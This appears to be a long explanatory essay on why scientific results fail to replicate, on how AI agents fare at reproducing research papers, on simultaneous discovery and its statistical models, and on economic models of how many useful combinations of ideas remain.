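For SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, Tyner and colleagues repeated studies behind 274 positive claims in the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a significant result in the original pattern for 151 of the claims (55 per cent). The team also applied 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent, so a single replication rate means little without its definition.

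SCORE also reran analyses on the original data, which should be much easier. About half of the claims came out exactly as published and about three-quarters at least approximately, according to the Center for Open Science, which helped lead the programme. Rerunning an analysis takes no laboratory skill, so the failures come from missing detail or errors.

Researchers hoped that AI systems could learn from the SCORE results to recognise papers that would not replicate. The systems' predictions were better than chance but far from perfect, according to The New York Times (2026).

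### Detail, skill or a wrong result

A replication can fail because the paper omitted a detail, the new team lacked a skill, or the original result was wrong. An omitted detail may be recorded elsewhere, for instance in another paper that used the same cells, and a program that processed both papers could supply it. No reader can recover a skill from text if nobody has written it down. A wrong result is worse than missing information because programs that mine papers treat it as fact.

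Small omissions add up. Suppose a paper leaves out 20 settings, and an experienced researcher chooses an acceptable value for each one 95 per cent of the time. The chance that all 20 are acceptable is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 per cent.

Missing details also make a failed replication less informative. Suppose that a finding has a 50 per cent chance of being true, that a well-run replication detects a true effect 90 per cent of the time, and that it reports a false one 5 per cent of the time. If the replication fails, the chance that the finding is true falls to

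0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent.

Now suppose that half of all replications lack some crucial detail and therefore have only a 5 per cent chance of a positive result whatever the truth. A true effect will now show up in 47.5 per cent of replications, and a failure leaves the finding with a chance of

0.525 / (0.525 + 0.95) ≈ 36 per cent.

Defenders of a finding can reasonably object that a failed replication was not a fair test. But they can make this objection to any failure, and people tend to notice differences in method only after they know the result. Errington and Denis's team describes a bone cancer study in which reviewers approved the choice of cell lines before the experiment, then blamed that choice when the replication failed.

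The Brazilian project offers some evidence about which explanation is more common, because several laboratories repeated the same experiment. Their results were closer to each other than to the original, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the published papers. But the typical gap between a repeat and the original was only about 1.2 times the gap between repeats. A missing detail could also explain the difference, since all the laboratories worked from the same incomplete description. More experienced teams got slightly stronger results, which suggests that skill may matter, but the relationship was weak and could be due to chance.

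### Recipes for molecules and materials

The chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses*, founded in 1921, publishes a procedure only after the laboratory of one of its editorial board members has repeated it. Over recent decades, about one submission in ten has failed this check. Contributors know that someone will test their instructions, and they give far more detail than an ordinary paper does, so the failure rate for ordinary published procedures is probably higher.

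Most recipes are in ordinary papers, and researchers have tried to learn from them in bulk. The *Dataset of Solution-based Inorganic Materials Synthesis Recipes Extracted from the Scientific Literature* (2021), from Gerbrand Ceder's group at Berkeley, contains 35,675 recipes that programs extracted from papers. Each lists the starting materials, the product, the quantities and the steps. The group also collected a similar number for reactions between solid powders. Researchers hoped that a model trained on these recipes could predict how to make a material nobody had made.

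Wenhao Sun, who had worked on the collections, later concluded with Nicholas David that they were of limited use for this purpose. Extraction produced a balanced chemical reaction from only about 28 per cent of the paragraphs on solid-state synthesis. The recipes also lacked variety. Chemists tend to use familiar starting materials and temperatures and rarely publish failed attempts, so a model trained on the recipes learns what chemists usually do but little about what would work better. The few recipes that broke the usual rules were more useful. When Sun and his colleagues tried to explain them, they arrived at new ideas about how solids react, which they then confirmed by experiment.

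Ceder's group tested mined recipes in the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory it set up in Berkeley. For each target compound, a program trained on published recipes suggested what to try first, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray diffraction patterns. In 2023 the group reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it targeted. Only 37 per cent of the 355 recipes it tried had produced their target.

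In 2024 Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues argued that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found serious errors in the automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns, and thought that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds. The predicted versions had two metals in separate, regular positions, whereas in the known versions the metals share positions at random. The two versions can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Ceder accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but maintained that the work showed what an autonomous laboratory could do.

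If the critics are right, the robots may have been following published instructions for materials close to ones other chemists had already made. The result would then be a useful test of whether a recipe can be repeated, but weak evidence that old recipes mined from the literature can guide the synthesis of new materials.

### Agents that rebuild AI papers

AI research should be the easiest to repeat from a description, because the whole experiment is a program. *PaperBench* (2025), a test from OpenAI, gives an AI agent one of 20 recent machine learning papers and asks it to write the code and reproduce the results without seeing the original code. A language model grades the work against detailed requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers.

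The best agent in the original comparison, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent on average. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 model scored about 27 per cent, while the best attempts by doctoral-level machine-learning researchers reached 41 per cent after 48 hours. Even experienced people scored less than 50 per cent in that time, which suggests that the time allowed, and perhaps the papers, limited the scores. The papers were not enough on their own even here, since OpenAI's team thanked the original authors for clarifying their methods.

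Most of the later, much higher scores come from a reduced version of the test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses this version and describes it as marking only whether the code is a correct implementation, without running the code or checking the results. On this version, o1 had scored 43 per cent. In 2025 DeepCode, a system from the University of Hong Kong, scored about 74 per cent, and on a subset of three papers it slightly outscored the human researchers. These scores show that agents can turn many descriptions into plausible programs, but not whether those programs would give the published numbers.

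Other tests separate the two tasks. CORE-Bench, from Princeton University, gives an agent a paper's code and data and asks it to run them and answer questions about the output. In 2024 the best agent completed 21 per cent of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025 an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 95 per cent after the researchers corrected errors in the marking, and they declared the benchmark solved. ReplicationBench asks agents to reproduce astrophysics results from the paper and its data, without the original code, and in 2025 the best models scored under 20 per cent. The two benchmarks cover different fields and tested different models, so the gap between the scores isn't a clean measure of how much the code helps, but it fits SCORE's findings. The New York Times reported that when SCORE's researchers had to write their own code, they got exactly the published result less than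 half of the time.

### Novices with a language model

Language models might also supply some of the detail that papers leave out, because they were trained on manuals, forums and thousands of similar papers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people in the laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked on a set of biology tasks for eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

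Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The models did very well on written biology tests, so this is a good example of the difference between knowing a description and being able to carry it out. It doesn't show how much the models would help an expert, because a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer, whereas a biologist may need only one missing setting. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones might help more.

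### Reporting, video and code

Many journals now ask authors to complete a checklist of details, but this is not enough. In 2019 Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues published a trial in which a journal randomly chose which authors submitting animal studies had to complete the ARRIVE checklist, a widely endorsed list of what such papers should report. The requirement made little difference, and no paper in either group complied with the whole list. Checks by people who have to follow the instructions, like those at *Organic Syntheses*, are more effective but take far more work.

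Video can show movements and appearances that are hard to describe, such as how a healthy culture of cells looks. In the novice trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. These ratings are only opinions, but they fit Collins's finding that most of the successful laser builders he studied had seen a working laser or spoken to somebody who had built one. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published filmed procedures since 2006. Each film records details that text doesn't contain and that a model trained only on text would miss. But a film can't reveal a factor that nobody knows is important. A film of the TEA laser would have shown the transformer, but not that its inductance mattered.

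Sharing code and data is the easiest way to make research more repeatable, at least for research done on computers. SCORE's researchers reproduced more claims from journals that required authors to share their data, and from more recent papers. Journals with such rules may also attract more careful authors, which could explain part of the difference. But data and code don't describe laboratory procedures, so someone with the complete data and code from a cancer experiment can check every calculation in the paper and still not know how to make the tumours grow.

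## Does simultaneous discovery show that ideas are latent in shared knowledge?

Scientists sometimes make the same discovery independently, probably because something they had in common put it within reach. If that was published knowledge, the idea was latent in the literature before any of them wrote it down. This reasoning works well for some famous cases, such as calculus. In many others, the discoverers shared a new instrument or observation, and counts from recent decades suggest that most ideas have only one discoverer.

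### Merton's claim about single discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Calculus, sunspots, oxygen and the telephone are on the list. Ogburn and Thomas thought an invention becomes close to inevitable once a culture contains the necessary elements.

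The Columbia University sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of simultaneous discovery, and in 1961 he proposed that single discoveries, rather than multiple ones, needed a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery usually has one author because everyone else stopped working on it when they read about it. One of Merton's more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry about priority as if a rival would otherwise make the discovery first.

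Unpublished findings are useful evidence because they can't discourage others from making the same discovery. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, kept much of his work on electricity to himself. In 1781 he found that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage, but this result did not appear in print until 1879. Georg Ohm rediscovered the law and published it in 1827, 46 years after Cavendish found it.

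Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful about inevitability. He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists it takes to make a solution likely. He also thought duplicate discoveries were useful, because scientists are more likely to notice a finding that several people report.

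### Different discoveries under one name

The lists can't show how common multiple discovery is, because their compilers looked only for multiples. Some of the entries are also doubtful. The historian Thomas Kuhn identified twelve people who grasped some part of the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, but found that most of their papers resembled each other only in fragments. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the conclusion that this "is not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Someone who knows the finished theory can easily read it into the work of all twelve.

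Any two discoveries look alike if they are described broadly enough. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Newton worked with quantities that change over time and Leibniz with infinitely small differences, and mathematicians found Leibniz's notation much easier to use. Calculus still counts as a simultaneous discovery because both men had the central insight that finding areas and finding slopes are inverse operations.

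### Blindfolded apple pickers

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pointed out that chance would produce some coincidences anyway. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. If an apple attracts μ hands on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that exactly k hands land on it:

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

With μ = 1, nobody reaches for about 368 of the 1,000 apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, two for each of 184, three for each of 61, and four or more for each of 19. Merton's collection had 179 double, 51 triple and 17 quadruple discoveries, and Price thought these counts fit the model well. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the model from 1978 onwards. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011) applies the same idea to theorems. It measures time from when somebody first thinks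 of the conjecture, and assumes that researchers work in isolation.

Under this model, a double discovery shows that the idea was on the tree, but not that somebody was bound to find it. The model also gives an estimate of how many ideas nobody has found. Suppose that a field has 900 discoveries that one person made and 90 that two people made independently. The formula implies that doubles divided by singles equals μ/2, so

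μ = 2 × 90 / 900 = 0.2.

It also implies that singles divided by unfound ideas equals μ, so the expected number of ideas that nobody found is

900 / 0.2 = 4,500.

People would have found only about 18 per cent of the ideas within reach. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many species a survey missed, from the numbers of species that turned up once and twice. The two steps combine into

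unfound = singles² / (2 × doubles).

### Why the estimate is fragile

The estimate depends heavily on the number of doubles, which are hard to count. Publication stops rivals before they complete the second discovery, and historians miss some of the coincidences that do occur. If these effects hid half of the doubles, the true counts would be 810 singles and 180 doubles, and the estimate would fall from 4,500 to about 1,800. If instead 30 of the 90 pairs were really different ideas, there would be 960 singles and 60 doubles, and the estimate would rise to 7,680.

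The assumption that every idea is equally easy to find matters even more. Suppose a field has about 470 easy ideas, which attract one discoverer each on average, and about 73,000 hard ones, which attract 0.01 each. It will also produce about 900 singles and 90 doubles, but it will leave about 73,000 ideas unfound instead of 4,500.

Merton's own figures suggest that ideas do differ in this way. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to doubles is μ/3, of quadruples to triples μ/4, and of quintuples to quadruples μ/5. One value of μ should fit all three ratios, but Merton's 179 doubles, 51 triples, 17 quadruples and 6 quintuples give estimates of about 0.85, 1.33 and 1.76. One would expect this rise if a few ideas attracted many discoverers, though historians may also have looked harder for rival claimants to famous discoveries.

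The pattern also appears in modern collections. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) compared Merton's list with Simonton's 1,434 cases, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 found using citations and a language model. In all four, cases with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts.

Li, Lin and Wu conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, but a long tail shows only that some ideas attract many discoverers. A great many others could still attract one or none. Their citation method also groups influential papers that share the same most-cited earlier paper, which doesn't show that the discoveries were independent. For example, they credit the double helix of DNA to Franklin and Gosling independently of Watson and Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

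In 1986, Simonton simulated six versions of the chance model, which produced the same distribution of multiple discoveries but different numbers of ideas that nobody found. A record of successful discoveries therefore isn't enough to determine how many remain. The calculation also treats the number of ideas available to discover as fixed, although new discoveries can make others possible, as economic models of the supply of ideas assume.

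### Old knowledge or a new instrument?

Even when two people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, that doesn't show the idea was latent in old knowledge. One way to check is to find out when the last thing they needed became available.

The telescope, which spread across Europe after 1608, made the simultaneous discovery of sunspots possible. By the end of 1611, Thomas Harriot in England, Johannes Fabricius and Christoph Scheiner in Germany, and Galileo in Italy had all seen the spots. They shared a new instrument and did not need to share a theory. Chinese astronomers had already logged spots visible to the naked eye for centuries. A Frankish chronicle also recorded a dark spot on the Sun for eight days in 807 and identified it as Mercury, which crosses the Sun in hours. A careful reader could have noticed the error, but the four discoveries came from observing the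 Sun rather than from reading older records.

Calculus, by contrast, required no new observation. Newton worked out his version in the mid-1660s and Leibniz his in the 1670s. Both built on published mathematics, including Descartes's use of equations to describe curves, from 1637, and earlier methods for finding slopes and areas. Leibniz saw some of Newton's papers in London in 1676, but he had already made his main discoveries, and historians now accept that the two worked independently. Calculus was latent in published work for perhaps 30 years before Newton developed it.

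Natural selection is an intermediate case. Darwin reached the idea in 1838 and Wallace in 1858, each after reading Thomas Malthus's 1798 essay, which argued that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Both had also travelled widely as naturalists and seen how species vary from place to place, observations that mattered but required no new instrument. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, had already stated the central idea in 1831, in an appendix to a book on timber for ships, where few naturalists noticed it. This suggests that the idea could be reached from ordinary knowledge by then, although convincing other biologists took the evidence that Darwin spent two decades collecting.

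Simultaneous discoveries in modern physics have come both from new experiments and from combining existing theory. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) describes how Burton Richter's and Samuel Ting's teams announced the same new particle, the J/psi, on 11 November 1974. Each team needed a powerful accelerator, and nobody could have established from earlier papers that the particle existed. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout, and independently Peter Higgs, combined recent theory to propose a mechanism that gives particles mass. Physicists needed a new accelerator to find the particle that confirmed it, 48 years later.

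### How often do rivals reach the same result?

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collects several attempts to measure how often it happens across a whole field.

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Projects of scientists surveyed in 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
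| US patents applied for in 1996–2012 | 0.02% |

The first figure is an extrapolation from a survey of 1,947 academics, in which 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy assumed that the average project was half finished. The third figure is probably too high because it includes authors who used a new word in two papers of their own. The patent figure counts only formal disputes over who invented something first, so it probably misses many cases.

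The protein figure, from the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, is the most reliable. Structural biologists normally deposit a finished structure in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished the same work without knowing about each other. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped* reports that they studied more than 1,600 such races. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), they found that the losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations, so teams that came second still got most of the credit.

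Under the Poisson formula, a rate of 3 per cent would mean about 16 unfound ideas for every one found. For proteins this has little to do with latent knowledge, because rival teams had chosen the same target for a new observation, which required crystallising the protein and measuring how it scattered X-rays. The figure for evolutionary medicine is more relevant, despite its faults, because a new technical word there usually meant that somebody had borrowed a concept from another field. This is close to the kind of connection Swanson looked for.

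Michaël Bikard of the business school INSEAD searched for pairs of biomedical papers that later articles often cite together in the same parenthesis, as people do when two papers report the same thing. He found 10,927 pairs. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and to appear at about the same time, often one after the other in the same journal issue. The method works only for papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full text, so the total doesn't show how common simultaneous discovery is. It also depends on scientists sharing credit. Bikard points out in INSEAD Knowledge that inventors, who work under different rules, don't share it in the same way.

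Kim and colleagues searched 332,518 physics papers for pairs from the same year that later work used in the most similar way, and found 18,417 candidate pairs. They checked 80 highly cited papers and judged that 64 belonged to simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, while the other 34 were independent. If the same share held for all the candidates, about 5 per cent of the physics papers would report a discovery that another paper made independently in the same year. The true share is probably lower, since the checked papers were highly cited and famous problems attract more rivals.

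*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) argues that AI preprints circulate so early that a team often cites a rival's work before publishing its own, which makes parallel discoveries look sequential. Similar papers, however, may reflect only a shared benchmark.

### How long does a latent idea wait?

Clancy uses the rates to estimate how long an idea would wait if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

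0.97²⁰ ≈ 54 per cent to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67 per cent.

At 10 per cent a year, the chance falls to 12 per cent. The higher rate may be realistic for obviously important ideas. Hill and Stein (2025) argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the most promising projects attract the most competitors. In their data, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

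By the same arithmetic, simultaneous discovery is poor evidence that an idea went undiscovered for a long time. If an idea has a constant 2.5 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the first discovery takes 40 years on average and the second takes another 40. The second would come within a year of the first only about 2.5 per cent of the time. For an idea that takes two years on average to be discovered, that figure is 39 per cent. If a field contained equal numbers of both kinds of idea, about 16 of every 17 discoveries repeated within a year would be of the two-year kind. Ideas that go undiscovered for decades should therefore mostly be discovered only once, or by people working many years apart, as Cavendish and Ohm were.

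Wars offer a rough test of whether groups that start with the same knowledge go on to find the same things. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists' citations to work from the other side fell by 85 per cent relative to before the war. Alessandro Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they became less alike each year until the war ended, although both sides had started with the same literature. The war also changed what governments wanted from scientists, so the loss of access to journals may not be the only cause.

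The separation of Soviet and American mathematics lasted much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. An American could have reached those results without new data, but apparently nobody Diaconis asked had done so.

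Clancy concludes that the most important ideas have several potential discoverers if people can see their importance in advance. The ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance is clear only afterwards. Links between two unconnected literatures should often be of this kind, because few people read both. But if the Albany team thought of treating Raynaud's disease with fish oil without having read Swanson, his best-known inference had a second discoverer within two years.

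Some ideas went undiscovered for far longer than these rates suggest. Euclid's geometry assumes in effect that exactly one line through a point off a given line is parallel to that line. Mathematicians tried for about 2,000 years to prove this from his other assumptions. Nikolai Lobachevsky in 1829 and János Bolyai in 1832 independently published consistent geometries in which this assumption is false, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had privately reached similar conclusions. They needed no new observations. The discovery probably came then because more people were willing to doubt Euclid after many failed proofs.

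The maser, which amplifies microwaves and preceded the laser, also came late. Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, cites a history of the laser according to which the necessary science and technology had existed for decades before Charles Townes combined them. Einstein had described the underlying process, stimulated emission, in 1917, and Townes built a working maser in 1954. But Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the same idea in Moscow at about the same time, which suggests that something had recently changed. The most likely candidate is wartime radar research, which had given physicists in several countries microwave equipment and the skill to use it.

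## How many useful combinations of existing ideas are left?

Nobody can count the useful combinations that remain, but there are probably far more than anyone could test. Each new idea can combine with all the earlier ones, so the pool keeps growing. Economists call growth from this process recombinant growth, and most who have modelled it conclude that it is limited by the cost of finding out which combinations work. By one measure, research has become much less productive, perhaps because the best combinations have already been found or because researchers no longer read widely enough to notice good ones.

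### Weitzman's hybrids

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared the making of ideas to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. In the simplest version, people cross ideas in pairs, and a stock of A ideas contains C(A) = A(A − 1)/2 pairs. The number of new pairs in a year, which Weitzman calls hybrids, is

H = C(A this year) − C(A last year).

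If 1 in 100 pairs of ideas yields a useful new idea, then a new idea added to 200 existing ones forms 200 new pairs and leads to about two more ideas. Added to 1,000 existing ideas, it leads to about ten. Because each new idea leads to more ideas as the total rises, the total would soon outgrow any exponential.

Knowledge doesn't grow like that, and Weitzman's explanation is that each hybrid takes money to develop. If a country spends a fraction s of its output Y on research and spreads the money evenly, each hybrid receives sY/H, and

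new ideas = H × π(sY/H),

where π is the probability that a hybrid succeeds, which rises with the money spent on it. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, work through what happens as hybrids multiply. Spending on each one shrinks towards zero, where the chance of success is roughly proportional to spending. H then cancels out, leaving

new ideas ≈ π′(0) × sY,

where π′(0) is how much the first dollar spent on a hybrid adds to its chance of success.

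Suppose that each $1 million spent on a hybrid idea adds one percentage point to its chance of success. A budget of $1 billion spread over 10,000 hybrids gives each one $100,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance, so about 10 succeed. Spread over a million hybrids, the same budget still produces about 10 successes. Weitzman concluded that growth depends mainly on the ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Hakken's developers faced this limit when they had 1.5 million hypotheses about ageing and tested three.

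Tsur and Zemel extend the model by letting a society choose how much to spend on research. If a society starts with too little capital, research may never be worthwhile, in which case its economy will stagnate, even if it has the same ideas to combine as a richer society.

The weak point of Weitzman's model is that it spreads research money evenly across hybrid ideas. The hybrids are all alike before anyone develops them, so a research director in the model can do no better. Real hybrids differ, and someone who could pick out the most promising thousandth would get much more from the same budget.

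### Charles Jones's recipes

Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how good the best combination is instead of how many there are. In his 2023 paper *Recipes and Economic Growth*, each idea is a recipe whose value is a random draw from some distribution, and society uses the best recipe found so far. If the distribution is exponential with an average of 1, the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is e^(−x). Among K recipes, the expected number worth more than x is K × e^(−x). This falls to one when x = ln K, so the best recipe is worth about ln K.

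If each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^N recipes. The table gives ln K for three ways of using the same ingredients. The exact averages are all about 0.6 higher.

| Ingredients | Best if each is tried alone | Best of all pairs | Best of all recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 13.9 |
| 40 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 27.7 |
| 80 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 55.5 |

Doubling the number of ingredients adds only 0.7 to the best value when people try them one at a time, but it doubles the best value when they try every recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the value of the best recipe. This is Jones's main result, and it does not depend on an unusual assumption about how often brilliant ideas occur.

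The column for pairs is less encouraging for literature-based discovery, which mostly proposes links between two concepts. Trying all the pairs is worth at most about twice as much as trying the ingredients singly, however many there are. The large gains come from recipes with many ingredients, but in the model a recipe with 20 ingredients is as likely to be good as one with two, which seems optimistic.

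The last column also assumes that somebody evaluates every recipe. With 40 ingredients there are about 1.1 trillion recipes, and evaluating one per second would take about 35,000 years. Jones replies that people can dismiss most recipes at a glance. He recalls a remark by the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream, and points out that chess grandmasters find good moves without examining every line of play. Only the recipes that might beat the current best take much time to evaluate, and in his model their number per researcher stays constant.

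This reply works for chicken ice cream, because people already know what chicken and ice cream taste like. It is less convincing for drugs, where many candidates look plausible and most fail. Jones also treats the value of each recipe as independent of the others. Recipes that share most of their ingredients probably have similar values, so a trillion recipes would amount to fewer than a trillion independent draws. He leaves this for later work but expects his result to hold if the similarity fades quickly.

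### Harder to beat without running out

Jones also proves that, whatever the distribution, the chance that the next recipe beats the best of K earlier ones is about 1/K. After a million recipes, for example, it is about 1 in a million. Improvements therefore get harder to find even if untried recipes never run out.

The size of each improvement depends on how common the very best recipes are, which is described by the upper tail of the distribution. With the exponential distribution, a new record beats the old one by 1 on average, which is a shrinking share of the record's value. In 1997 Samuel Kortum modelled growth with a Pareto distribution, whose tail is much thicker. For example, if the chance that a recipe is worth more than x is 1/x², the best of K recipes is worth about √K, or about 4.5 for 20 recipes and more than a million for 2^40. Each record then beats the last by a similar proportion.

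The two kinds of tail lead to different predictions about patents. With Kortum's tail, a constant number of improvements each year is enough for steady growth. This fits the US Patent Office's record of granting about 40,000 patents to Americans in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But in 2019 it granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this rise would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, so he favours the thinner tail, with a growing number of small improvements.

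Changes in patent law explain some of the increase. Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, which Bryan Kelly and colleagues identified by comparing each patent's text with that of earlier and later patents. The number of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century, but it fell sharply during the Second World War and was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence is better for Jones's model than for Kortum's, but it isn't strong. If Jones is right, a great many useful combinations remain, and nearly all of them are only slightly better than something people already have.

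### Ranking the combinations

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have studied what happens when somebody can predict which combinations will work. *Superhuman Science* (2022) treats the discovery of drugs and materials as a costly search in several stages. In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), they object that Jones's model depends on exhaustive evaluation. In their model, a program or a scientist's intuition gives each of the 2^N designs a probability of success. The researcher tests the designs from most to least likely to succeed, and stops when one succeeds or when the next design's chance of success times the value of a success is less than the cost of testing it.

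Suppose a success is worth $100 million, a test costs $2 million, and about 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work. If nothing distinguishes the candidates, each has a 1 per cent chance, so a test brings in $1 million on average and none is worth running. Now suppose a program identifies 50 of the candidates with a 10 per cent chance each, which leaves about 0.5 per cent for each of the rest. Testing the 50 one at a time until one works finds a drug 99.5 per cent of the time and takes about 10 tests on average. The program's information alone therefore raises the expected profit from zero to about $80 million.

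A better ranking can make more candidates worth testing, as it does here, or show that most of a long list isn't worth paying to test.

Time is the main obstacle. If each test takes a year, 10 tests in a row take a decade, and a rival may find the drug first. The company could run its tests at the same time, but then an extra test pays off only if all the others fail. With the figures above, it should run 16 at once, which would find a drug about 81 per cent of the time and make about $49 million on average. Faster tests make it practical to test one at a time and stop after a success, so better predictions and faster testing are each worth more when the other improves. Agrawal and colleagues warn that AI may add little to discovery without heavy investment in testing. They suggest robotic laboratories that feed each result back into the predictions.

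The basic model also assumes that a positive test is always right. If some positives are false, as in the earlier example of 10,790 proposed links, a researcher who stops at the first positive may stop at a false one.

### The slowest stage

More recent work has concentrated on the stages of research that AI doesn't speed up. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write scientific productivity as a product of four terms:

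productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests.

They argue that any of the four terms can hold back the rest. Multiplication alone doesn't quite show this, because a tenfold gain in one term would raise the product tenfold however low the others were. A stage is a bottleneck only if gains in the other stages can't make up for it.

Agrawal and colleagues summarise a 2026 model of the whole economy by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In the model, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 per cent above its previous path after 20 years and 19 per cent above after 40, because people still do the tasks that improve slowest. In related work, Jones estimates that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 per cent. Similarly, if automation removes one hour from a three-hour job, the remaining two hours limit a worker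 to at most 1.5 times as many jobs.

Experiments take most of the time and money in research, so a machine that only reads and proposes ideas would probably achieve little if researchers still had to run as many experiments. A good ranking of candidates reduces that number. If each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of success, a researcher needs about 100 tests to find a drug. If the chance is 10 per cent, the researcher needs about 10.

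AI may also change which questions scientists choose. In a model by Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, AI does not consistently encourage or discourage ambitious research. Under some conditions, scientists advance in equal steps, each ending exactly at the limit of what the AI can do. If real scientists do this, they might not try combinations just beyond that limit, even though people could have reached them without AI.

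### What patents and papers show

Patents are convenient for testing these theories because the US Patent Office labels each one with codes for the technologies it uses. In 2001 Lee Fleming studied about 17,000 patents granted in May and June 1990, treating the codes as components and later citations as a sign of usefulness. Patents that used unfamiliar components or combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more, with more failures and more breakthroughs.

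Variation in payoffs is useful to anyone who can test several options and stop at a good one. Suppose one project has a 10 per cent chance of earning 100, another has a 50 per cent chance of earning 20, and each costs 2 to try. Both earn 10 on average before costs. Trying the long shot first, and the safer project only if it fails, earns an average of 15.2 after costs, while the reverse order earns 12. Weitzman proved a general version of this result in 1979, and Agrawal and colleagues build their model on it.

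Two studies of patents disagree about the trend in new combinations of technologies, but neither suggests that such combinations are becoming scarce. Hyejin Youn and colleagues found that a roughly constant share of US patents from 1790 to 2010 introduced a new combination, while the creation of entirely new technology codes had slowed greatly. They described the space of possible combinations as practically infinite. Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas, whose results Jones reports, found that the share of patents with a new combination rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. More than 80 per cent of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents.

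A new combination of codes may have little value, though. An inventor can always add one more component to an old device, and the novelty requirement at patent offices rewards people for finding a combination that nobody has used.

The best evidence comes from a 2013 study of 17.9 million scientific papers by Brian Uzzi and colleagues. For each pair of journals in a paper's reference list, they measured whether the two appeared together more or less often than expected by chance. Papers that mostly cited familiar pairs but also included a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the 5 per cent most cited in their field and year. Teams were over a third more likely than lone authors to add unusual pairs to familiar ones.

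This supports the idea that connections people rarely make have some value when used sparingly. But citations measure attention rather than usefulness, and unusual combinations that fail are seldom published.

### The rising cost of ideas

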